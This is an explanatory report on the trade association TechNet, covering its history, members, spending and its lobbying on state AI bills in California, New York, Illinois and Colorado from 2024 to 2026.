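# TechNet and its lobbying on state AI laws

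## What TechNet is, who belongs to it and what it spends

TechNet, short for Technology Network, is a US trade association that member companies fund to lobby on their shared interests. It started in 1997, is based in Washington, D.C., and lobbies in all fifty states. Linda Moore, a former deputy political director in the Clinton White House, is its president and chief executive. TechNet opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. It has tried to block or narrow many other state AI bills and wants Congress to set one national standard that would override state laws on AI development.

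A trade association's staff track bills, settle on a position that members can accept, and present it to legislators in meetings, letters and testimony. This gives small companies a lobbyist in capitals where they could not afford their own, and lets large companies supplement their own lobbying without using their names. Axios, reporting on a batch of new TechNet members in October 2024, said growing companies want help to "fight off any bills they don't want". TechNet is a business league under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, a status that does not cap its lobbying or require it to publish what each member pays.

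### Origins

TechNet grew out of the campaign against a 1996 California ballot measure that would have made it easier for shareholders to sue companies. After voters rejected the measure, Jim Barksdale, who ran the browser company Netscape, and the venture capitalist John Doerr used the campaign's leftover money to start TechNet, according to Stanford Magazine's *She's Got Washington Wired* (2000). TechNet's *Our Founders* also names John Chambers, then head of the network equipment maker Cisco, and TechNet now calls Chambers and Doerr co-founders.

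Doerr told Edge, an online magazine, that the lawyers behind such measures needed to win only once, in one state, while companies would have to keep beating them until the country had "uniform national standards". Congress set those standards in 1998 with the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act. According to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act Of 1998*, the act forced plaintiffs into federal court and let federal courts halt state class actions. This is an example of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says Silicon Valley companies led the push for the act, and TechNet counted limits on shareholder suits among its early victories, along with more visas for foreign workers. TechNet's case for a single federal AI standard resembles Doerr's argument about securities law.

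In its first years TechNet worked mostly on access to politicians and campaign money. Nine months after its founding, its vice-president for public policy spoke of "face-time" with politicians in The Irish Times' *Digerati and lawmakers in cautious courtship*. In the 2000 election cycle TechNet gave $137,034 to federal candidates, split nearly evenly between the parties, while a leading rival association gave $6,984. Rob Atkinson, then at the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, complained in eWeek's *The D.C. Insider* (2001) that TechNet had become "more of a dating service" for politicians and chief executives. TechNet had no Washington office at the time and did not announce plans for one until 2005 (Mark, 2005, *White House Official to Head TechNet*).

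Moore has led TechNet for more than a decade, and the state programme has become its main selling point to members under her leadership. She credits much of the programme's growth to David Edmonson, whom TechNet promoted to senior vice president to run it.

### Members and leaders

TechNet has over 100 members. TechNet's *Our Story* puts their combined workforce at more than 5 million people, in fields from e-commerce and gig work to energy and venture capital. Most members do not build large AI models. Many buy or adapt AI systems and use them on customers or staff, so they have a stake in many more bills than those aimed at AI laboratories.

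The AI laboratories joined within a fairly short span. TechNet announced OpenAI and the data company Scale AI together, and Moore said their membership strengthened its position as the leading US organisation working with lawmakers on AI regulation. Anthropic followed in the next batch, with the payments company Block. Cohere, which builds models for businesses, joined on October 1, 2024, alongside the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and the chipmaker TSMC. TechNet's *Member Announcements* later added the model developer Liquid AI and the video-generation company Runway, among others. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and the payments company Stripe joined in 2026, according to TechNet's *Media* page.

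A ten-member Executive Council leads TechNet. Mamoon Hamid became its chair on June 30, 2026, for a two-year term, succeeding Aparna Bawa of Zoom. Hamid is a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, where Doerr is chairman. Doerr and Chambers no longer sit on the council, though TechNet describes both as active members. Kerry McLean of the software company Intuit is vice chair. The other eight members come from Google, Amazon, Nasdaq, Box, Etsy, Proof, CrowdSmart and TechNexus Venture Collaborative.

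Google and Amazon are the only companies on that list that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. OpenAI and Anthropic pay dues but have no seat. TechNet calls its positions "member-endorsed", but they are not always unanimous. Anthropic has disagreed with TechNet over bills on frontier models.

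### The state team

Eight regional executive directors do most of the work in the states. Robert Boykin, for instance, handles Arizona, California, Hawaii and Nevada, according to TechNet's *People* page. California also has a deputy director and a director of strategic affairs. One staff member, Jarrett Catlin, advises only on state AI policy. Of the 27 people in TechNet's staff directory, 13 work on state policy and five on federal policy.

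Thirteen people cannot attend every hearing in fifty state capitals, so TechNet also hires contract lobbyists, local professionals who represent several clients at once. In Virginia, the register published by the Virginia Public Access Project lists both Margaret Durkin, TechNet's regional director, who works from Pennsylvania, and Melissa Assalone, a contract lobbyist at The 51 Group. TechNet can have few lobbyists in a state. When its Wisconsin lobbyist came off the state's register in February 2026, Edmonson, who runs the whole programme, registered there two days later, according to the Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *TechNet* page.

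TechNet also offers its members time with legislators. It holds lobby days in the more important capitals, when company representatives go from office to office with TechNet staff. Its State Policy Conference in Orlando in November 2025 brought 22 policymakers together with nearly 120 company representatives. Some events are smaller. In July 2024, TechNet invited Maryland's House Economic Matters Committee and Senate Finance Committee to an evening at a Baltimore steakhouse and paid for it alone, according to a filing with the Maryland State Ethics Commission (2024). TechNet also runs federal and state political action committees (PACs), which collect donations and pass them to candidates.

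### The money

No single record shows what TechNet spends on lobbying. The broadest is the Form 990, the return that tax-exempt bodies file each year with the Internal Revenue Service. Cause IQ's *TechNet* gives the main figures from the 2023 form, and AssociationExecs' *TechNet* gives those for 2024. Federal lobbying reports come out every quarter, and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), from the political reform group Issue One, compares the technology industry's filings for spring 2026. Congress.wiki totals the amounts that Avoq, an outside lobbying firm, reported for its TechNet work. ProPublica's *Technology Network (Technet) Federal Pac* covers the federal PAC.

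| Item | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 2023 | $13,678,213 | Cause IQ |
| Total expenses | 2023 | $12,430,453 | Cause IQ |
| Total revenue | 2024 | $15,752,072 | AssociationExecs |
| Total expenses | 2024 | $15,732,078 | AssociationExecs |
| Federal lobbying | April to June 2026 | $440,000 | Issue One |
| Payments to Avoq | Four quarterly reports | $240,000 | Congress.wiki |
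| Federal PAC spending | 2024 | $45,466 | ProPublica |
| Federal PAC spending | January and February 2025 | $3,527 | ProPublica |

TechNet's revenue rose by an average of 13.9 percent a year over the eight years to 2023, according to Intellispect's *Technology Network*, and by another 15 percent in 2024. Expenses rose faster than revenue in 2024, leaving almost no surplus. TechNet's PAC is tiny, and in 2024 it gave far less than TechNet gave in the 2000 cycle.

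The $440,000 is small compared with the nearly $6 million that Meta reported for the same three months, or Anthropic's $1.97 million, a record for that company. Four such quarters would total $1.76 million, about a ninth of TechNet's 2024 revenue. Only part of the money went to AI lobbying. TechNet's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the quarter also lists tariffs, the electricity grid, self-driving vehicles and radio spectrum. Avoq's fees are not an additional expense, since an association's federal total should already include what it pays outside firms.

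These reports show little about state lobbying. The federal disclosure law is meant to record contacts with Congress and federal agencies, and the four lobbyists TechNet named for the quarter are all on its Washington staff. An association may choose to report under the tax code's definition of lobbying, which also includes work on state legislation. Its total may then include some state spending, but the report would not list that amount separately.

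The rest of TechNet's lobbying spending has to be looked up state by state, and each state has its own disclosure rules. Washington State's records are unusually informative. A 2022 filing with its Public Disclosure Commission, *Palattao Burnes Strategies lobbying for TECHNOLOGY NETWORK*, lists the fee for one contract lobbyist as $4,583.33 a month, or $55,000 a year. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to file quarterly reports of their lobbying payments with the Secretary of State. CalMatters' *Tech Net* page, part of a database that the news organisation built from government records, is a better guide to what TechNet does there. It has 197 entries for testimony by TechNet's lobbyists and lists positions on 88 bills, but it doesn't include lobbying payments.

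Members also lobby separately from TechNet. Alphabet, Google's parent, paid for 111 federal lobbyists of its own in the second quarter of 2026. Leaving out such spending understates the lobbying behind a position that TechNet and its largest members share. Attributing it to TechNet would be worse, because companies also lobby for things that TechNet opposes. Adding members' spending to TechNet's can also count a dollar twice, once as a member's dues and again when TechNet spends it.

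### The 87 percent claim

TechNet says on its website that its state team worked on 808 bills in 2025 and that its position prevailed on 87 percent of them, or about 703. An earlier version of the page gave the same rate for 2024, on 775 bills. Neither version explains what counts as prevailing.

Most bills fail regardless of lobbying. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI in 2025 and adopted about 100. A group that opposed all of them but attended no hearings would have "prevailed" on about 90 percent, so by that comparison 87 percent is not evidence of influence.

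The comparison is rough and may understate TechNet's success. The 808 bills were not all about AI, and bills on other subjects may pass more or less often. TechNet also supports some bills, and a supporter who does nothing loses nine times in ten. Suppose it backed one bill in five and opposed the others, and a tenth of each group passed. It would then get its way 74 percent of the time by doing nothing (nine-tenths of the opposed bills plus one-tenth of the supported ones), and its 87 percent would look respectable. That split is plausible, since of the ten 2024 bills at the top of CalMatters' list, TechNet supported four, two of them on child pornography, and opposed six.

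TechNet's choice of bills can also raise or lower its win rate. If it supports bills that are sure to pass, its rate goes up. If it ignores hopeless bills and opposes only those with real momentum, its rate goes down, because those bills are more likely to pass than the average bill. Even so, if each bill it opposed had a 30 percent chance of passing, it would win about 70 percent of the time without lobbying at all.

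Amendments also complicate the count. Lobbyists often take the position "oppose unless amended", a formal promise to drop their opposition if the sponsor makes named changes. If the sponsor makes half of those changes and the bill passes, TechNet could count the result as a win or a loss. Testing the 87 percent claim would require a list of the 808 bills with TechNet's position and the outcome for each, and a set of similar bills it did not lobby on. Without that information, the figure is a promotional claim, and the histories of particular bills are better evidence.

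### Coalition letters and the other groups

That history is easy to misread because trade associations often act together. Typically one group drafts a letter to a bill's sponsor or a committee, and others, sometimes dozens, sign it, which takes little effort. A signature is good evidence that TechNet held a position, but not that it wrote the arguments or lobbied legislators directly. A letter on TechNet's own letterhead, or testimony from one of its lobbyists, is stronger evidence that it did the work itself.

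The same groups work together in different combinations. In 2026 TechNet and three other associations issued a joint statement about their court brief in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. TechNet also leads coalitions, such as the Streaming Access and Choice Alliance, which it launched in September with Amazon, Netflix and YouTube (TechNet, 2026).

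Four other groups appear often in fights over state AI bills. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) represents employers of every kind in Sacramento and often organises the business coalition against a bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which signed the Anthropic statement, is an older technology association with a strong interest in competition and trade policy. Chamber of Progress presents itself as a centre-left technology group and aims its arguments at Democrats. NetChoice is best known for suing states over their internet laws, so the $60,000 it reported for federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 is a poor measure of its activity.

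### Terms in the bills

State AI bills distinguish between developers and deployers. A developer is a company that builds an AI system, and a deployer is a company or agency that uses it on customers, workers or applicants. For example, a bank that buys software to screen loan applications is a deployer. Many bills apply only to high-risk AI systems, which are those that help decide matters such as hiring, lending, housing or health care.

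Lobbyists often care more about how a law is enforced than about the duties it imposes. A private right of action lets individuals sue over a breach. Without one, enforcement is left to the state, usually its attorney general. Business groups tend to resist private rights of action because the number of possible plaintiffs has no obvious limit, which is also why Doerr fought the ballot measure in 1996. They tend to favour a right to cure, which gives a company time to fix a violation before the state penalises it.

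The industry calls differing state laws a "patchwork" and proposes federal preemption as the remedy. Preemption can restrict states to different degrees. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states add stricter rules, while a federal ceiling prevents them from doing so. A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, and Congress could impose one with or without federal rules to replace them.

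## Bills on the most advanced AI models, 2024 to 2026

TechNet's lobbying on frontier models is most fully documented in California, where Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on them. TechNet opposed the first, SB 1047, outright, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. TechNet took an "oppose unless amended" position on its narrower successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

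### What SB 1047 required in March 2024

As it stood on March 20, 2024, California's SB 1047 applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and any others likely to perform about as well (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). Wiener put the largest existing models at about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same 10^26 figure for its reporting rules.

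Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Such capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological or nuclear weapon, or causing $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that made this determination had to certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

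A developer that could not make it could still train the model, but first had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer then had to test the trained model and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Cloud companies' duties included checking the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

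### The March letter and the amendments

On March 26, 2024, Ronak Daylami of CalChamber wrote to the committee on behalf of eight groups, including TechNet, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Association of National Advertisers. TechNet signed through its lobbyist Dylan Hoffman. CCIA (2024), also one of the eight, published the letter. The committee described the coalition as led by CalChamber, so the arguments may not have been TechNet's own.

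The signers argued that computing power is a poor proxy for danger because a small model built for harm could be riskier than a large one built responsibly. They also said any fixed threshold would be obsolete within a year. Wiener replied that average performance rises predictably with computing power, and that above 10^26 operations nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities without testing. The committee did agree that the clause on models with similar performance was unclear.

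By June that clause was gone, and the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Further amendments let the state adjust the operations threshold from 2027. The bill still selected models by size, so the basic objection stood. This criticism was reasonable, but it was hard to reconcile with the coalition's concern for startups, because a law that covered small, dangerous models would have to regulate the small companies that make them.

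The letter also argued that the bill would prevent frontier training altogether, because a developer could not certify a model without first training and testing it. The committee pointed out that this was a misreading. The bill only required developers to determine *whether* they could certify a model, and the committee expected that most could not do so before training and would go ahead with safeguards instead.

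SB 1047 at first let developers avoid most of its duties by certifying, before training, that a model was safe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quoted the coalition's complaint about this procedure and called it confusing to assess a model "before it exists". The committee removed the procedure in June. The coalition's signers may not have welcomed the change, because every developer of a covered model now had to meet those duties. In August Wiener also let developers specify their tests before release instead of before training. CalChamber was still telling its readers that month that the bill required a positive safety determination before training began.

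Liability for other people's misuse was harder to settle. Under the March text, a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. The signers wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable. Wiener's August amendments partly met this demand. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explains that developers now owed "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of "reasonable assurance". They faced civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, and were responsible for a harm only if their model had caused or materially enabled it. If an attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch, Calvin wrote, the original developer would not be liable.

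A careless developer could still be liable for what someone else did with its model. But CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged Assembly members to vote no, overstated the remaining risk when it said developers would be responsible for "any potential harm" from models built on theirs.

The signers also said that the shutdown and incident-reporting rules would discourage open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that anyone can run or modify it. The developer cannot switch off those copies or monitor how people use them. The June amendments limited both rules to copies under the developer's control. In August Wiener amended the bill so that anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune (further train) a covered model would have no duties as a developer. These changes dealt with the practical problems,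 but some legal risk remained because a developer cannot recall published weights that turn out to be dangerous.

Finally, the coalition said frontier safety was a federal matter. It warned of a patchwork of state rules and wanted California to wait for guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Wiener doubted that Congress and the White House would act together. The Senate committee noted that seven companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already promised the White House that they would adopt safeguards similar to those in the bill. Wiener could have satisfied this objection only by dropping the bill. Waiting was also risky because a new president could reverse the federal work. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

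The August amendments addressed two of the letter's smaller complaints by removing the threat of perjury charges and the Frontier Model Division. CalChamber acknowledged some of the changes but said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill.

### The final bill and the veto

The last clear record of TechNet's position on SB 1047 is the Assembly committee's June register, which lists TechNet as opposed. It lists BSA, another software association, as "oppose unless amended." CalChamber issued an August alert on behalf of a coalition but named no other members, so the alert is weak evidence of TechNet's view of the amended bill.

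The final bill kept the safety protocols, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It also required outside audits, which the March version did not. According to FastDemocracy, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day.

Other groups then led the public campaign for a veto. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists eight signers of a letter to the governor, including NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group but not TechNet. SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association sent a separate letter, *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), on August 30. No veto request from TechNet has been found.

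Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. His reasons, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes, partly matched those in the March letter. He said that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, another of the coalition's complaints. But he rejected the argument that California should leave the matter to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

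The overlap does not show that TechNet or the coalition persuaded Newsom. He had also heard objections from many others, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Representative Zoe Lofgren, both California Democrats, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. After the veto, he put Li in charge of an expert group to propose new rules, according to Fortune (2024).

### SB 53 and the working group report

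Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In their June 2025 report, they favored making developers disclose how they manage risk. They also backed a system for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation of models. They advised against using thresholds based on a developer's size to decide which companies to cover, and said that computing power worked best as an initial filter.

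No separate TechNet comment on the report has been found, but TechNet relied on it in two joint letters about SB 53. The bill's supporters relied on it too. In a letter to Newsom, Encode (2025) and its allies matched the bill's main provisions to passages in the report. Both sides had grounds to cite it. The report supported TechNet's view that a small company could build a dangerous model, and it urged caution in publishing specific vulnerabilities. It gave less support to TechNet's position on whistleblowers. TechNet and its allies wanted to limit protection to reports of illegal acts, while the working group suggested that lawmakers consider also covering reports of dangerous conduct that broke no existing law.

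SB 53 mainly required large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It left out the most contested parts of SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut models down and banned the release of dangerous ones.

In July 2025, CalChamber, TechNet and other trade groups took the position "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. Their letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a July 16 hearing. The table compares their main requests with the bill's September 5 text.

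| Request in July | Text of September 5 |
|---|---|
| Cover models by risk, whatever the developer's size | Not met: the strictest duties applied only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Limit the attorney general's power to redefine which developers are covered | Met: the Department of Technology would advise the Legislature instead |
| Simplify the overlapping definitions of risk | Largely met |
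| Require less detail in published safety plans | Largely met |
| Let developers use existing model cards for transparency reports | Met |
| Stop defining contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules | Met: the bill no longer protected contractors |
| Allow more flexibility in the 15-day deadline for incident reports | Partly met: the deadline stayed, but developers could amend a report later |
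| State that developers are not responsible for models that others modify | Not met in the terms requested |
| Give companies 60 days to cure a violation | Not met |

Lawmakers went further on contractors than the coalition had asked in its letter. The coalition had suggested that the bill could still protect them under a different label, such as "covered person". The September text left out the 30-day period that the committee had proposed in July for companies to cure some minor first violations. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

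The Assembly committee said that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". These changes are better evidence of TechNet's influence than the SB 1047 veto, because several of them closely followed written requests that TechNet had signed. But TechNet shares the credit with other groups such as Chamber of Progress, which had also complained about vague definitions and overly detailed disclosures.

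After the changes, TechNet, CalChamber and CCIA sent a second letter that welcomed the "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They again asked for risk-based coverage and a 60-day right to cure. They also wanted better protection for trade secrets and objected that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the law. Morrison Foerster reports that the Consumer Technology Association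 asked Newsom for a veto, but the only position it reports for TechNet is "oppose unless amended."

### TechNet's divided members

Anthropic and OpenAI, both TechNet members, disagreed about SB 1047. *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*, a repost of an article from The Verge, quotes both companies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Wiener that the bill would slow progress and that the federal government should regulate AI instead, which was close to TechNet's view. After the August amendments, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* counts Anthropic as a supporter, but Amodei's wording was more guarded.

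Anthropic openly disagreed with TechNet on SB 53. In its letter of support, which the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic agreed that federal rules would be better than a state patchwork but said that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the technical mandates in SB 1047. Anthropic had a commercial reason to support the bill too, since it already published much of what SB 53 required and the law would hold its competitors to the same standard. The committee's September register lists OpenAI as neither a supporter nor an opponent, so TechNet's position on SB 53 should not be attributed to OpenAI.

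The July letter acknowledged these divisions. One heading referred to "competing viewpoints in industry" and warned legislators against giving some companies a competitive advantage. An "oppose unless amended" position suits an association whose members disagree, because it gives formal opposition to members that dislike a bill and a list of changes that would end the opposition to those that can accept it.

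A position taken by the association can still leave some members worse off. TechNet and its allies wanted SB 53 to cover risky models from developers of any size, so the bill could have applied to smaller companies, including some TechNet members. The many members that do not train frontier models would have had no duties under the bill. TechNet's signature therefore shows what the association was willing to say on its members' behalf, but not how many of them agreed or how strongly.

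### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025, before SB 53 became law. Like SB 53, it required safety plans and incident reports, but it gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators sent to Governor Kathy Hochul set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

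The final, milder law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). It keeps the 72-hour deadline but lowers the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, the same as California's cap. Companies subject to both laws had an obvious interest in that change, but the figures do not show who secured it.

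Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the California and New York laws but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). California had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 less than a year earlier, but that concession helps developers less if they must undergo audits in Illinois.

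No TechNet letter, testimony or registered position on the RAISE Act or SB 315 has been found. TechNet lobbies in both states and may well have worked on the bills in private meetings or through other groups. But there is no evidence that it brought about New York's lower fines or that it fought the Illinois audits and lost.

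## Bills on automated decisions, chatbots and AI-made content, 2024 to 2026

SB 1047 and SB 53 addressed how a handful of companies build their most capable models, but most state AI bills address what people use AI for, such as screening tenants or talking to teenagers. Bills on automated decisions usually impose duties on deployers as well as developers, so they reach banks, hospitals and school districts that have never trained a model. TechNet worked on or tracked 465 state AI bills in 2024, nearly seven times the 2023 number, according to slides TechNet (2024) presented to a Colorado task force that October.

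### What Colorado's SB 24-205 required

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, often called the Colorado AI Act, on May 17, 2024, and it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. It covered high-risk AI systems, which help make what the act called "consequential decisions". It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system puts people at an unlawful disadvantage because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait.

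Developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if they followed the act's specific rules, which included giving deployers a statement about the system. The state could still try to prove that a developer had not used reasonable care.

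The law required deployers to run a risk management program and complete annual impact assessments. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) ranks these among the law's most burdensome requirements. An employer that used software to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to check every year whether the rankings disadvantaged a protected group. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software, explain rejections and offer an appeal. The law put the attorney general in charge of enforcement, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation (The Colorado Sun, 2025).

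TechNet's lobbyists registered their position on Colorado's SB24-205 as "amending" from April 16, 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Google took the same position, while the Consumer Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce registered as opposed. TechNet's contract lobbying firm also opposed the bill on behalf of another client, the South Metro Denver Chamber. At a House hearing on May 4, TechNet's Ruthie Barko testified "to amend the bill", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024). The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, testified against it.

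### TechNet's requests to the task force

In June 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, published a letter proposing changes to the new law. TechNet built its October presentation around that letter, and much of the text on its slides comes from the three officials. TechNet's own comments are shorter and more cautious.

TechNet asked for clearer definitions of "high-risk system", "consequential decision" and "substantial factor". The definition of "substantial factor" determined how much a system had to contribute to a decision before the law applied. If a loan officer makes the final choice after reading a computer-generated score, a narrow definition could exempt the bank.

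TechNet called the consumer appeal "untenable in its current form" and said it had already asked for the provision to be removed. The officials had suggested letting consumers complain to the attorney general instead. TechNet also wanted to restore a right to cure and remove what it called a "backdoor PRA", or private right of action. It did not explain the phrase, but it was presumably worried that plaintiffs would use a breach of the act to support lawsuits under other laws. Neither of these requests appears in the passages TechNet quoted from the June letter, so they are better evidence of its own priorities than the points it endorsed.

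TechNet was less eager about two of the officials' ideas. The officials had proposed replacing advance disclosures with investigations after the fact, and TechNet said only that it was "open to exploring" this. It argued that advance disclosures could not account for every setting where someone might use a system. The officials had also proposed regulating developers instead of the smaller companies that use their software. TechNet had questions about how the law applied to deployers but did not want "this exact approach". The change would have moved costs from members that deploy AI to those that develop it.

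Finally, TechNet said a delay would be "prudent" because it would give Colorado time to match its definitions to other states' laws. In a joint presentation in December, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, Champoux (2024) spoke for the Colorado Technology Association and its "partners", TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The three groups wanted to push the start date to 2027 and end the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. They also wanted to require the attorney general to have reasonable cause to suspect a violation before demanding documents.

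### Two failed rewrites and a delay

Rodriguez tried to revise the law in May 2025 with SB 25-318. The Colorado Technology Association opposed the bill, and TechNet again asked for amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025). Weiser called the bill "inadequate" and recommended a delay if legislators could not fix it in time (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). Rodriguez then moved to kill his bill, and the committee agreed, five to two.

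Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session that August. Consumer Reports, the ACLU of Colorado and AARP, which represents older Americans, testified in support of Rodriguez's new bill, SB 25B-004. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-004* (2025) lists Andrew Wood of TechNet among the many business witnesses who wanted amendments. NetChoice opposed the bill outright.

Legislators thought they had a deal on Sunday, August 24. By Monday it had collapsed over joint and several liability, which would have let an injured person recover full damages from either the developer or the deployer. The Colorado Sun quoted Rodriguez as saying that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* also describes objections from public bodies. Neither account names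 TechNet among the groups that broke the deal.

Rodriguez cut the bill down to a postponement until June 30, 2026. Polis signed it on August 28, according to Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025).

### The xAI lawsuit and the replacement law

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law violated free speech, equal protection and other constitutional guarantees. Among other provisions, xAI challenged an exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026).

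The Justice Department (2026) intervened on xAI's side on April 24, a few months after President Trump ordered it to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It argued that deployers required to watch for unequal outcomes would be pressured to adjust their systems by race or sex, and that doing so would itself be discrimination. Supporters of the law could reply that a company cannot tell whether a system is biased without comparing its results across groups. The court has not ruled on either argument.

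On April 27 a magistrate judge granted the parties' joint request to bar Weiser from investigating or penalising violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for an injunction. The Washington Legal Foundation published a commentary calling the order a win for the Justice Department's task force, but the judge did not consider whether the law was constitutional. TechNet does not appear on the docket.

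Legislators were already negotiating a replacement. Polis had convened a private working group in 2025 that included unions, consumer groups and business associations, and its members all endorsed a draft in March 2026. That draft became SB 26-189. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

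The new law drops the risk management programs and annual impact assessments. Developers must give deployers technical documentation covering a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with such a system and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe the system's role in plain language. People can correct factual errors in their data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

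These duties begin on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's suit could delay them. The April order also covers the replacement law. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to file its motion, and the docket showed no motion by mid-November. Unless the parties change their agreement, Weiser probably cannot enforce the law in its first weeks. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy and civil liberties group EPIC, points out that the rewrite removed many of the provisions xAI challenged, which could make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

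### What TechNet got in Colorado

SB 26-189 includes the right to cure that TechNet wanted. For actions brought before 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The law takes effect in 2027, as the joint presentation had requested. TechNet also got most of what it wanted on private lawsuits, since the law creates no new right to sue. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the bill sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers.

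The new law keeps the consumer appeal as a right to request human review. Whether its definitions are narrower is disputed. It applies only to systems that process personal data and "materially influence" a decision, but BSA's *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026) argued that the bill would broaden the law's scope.

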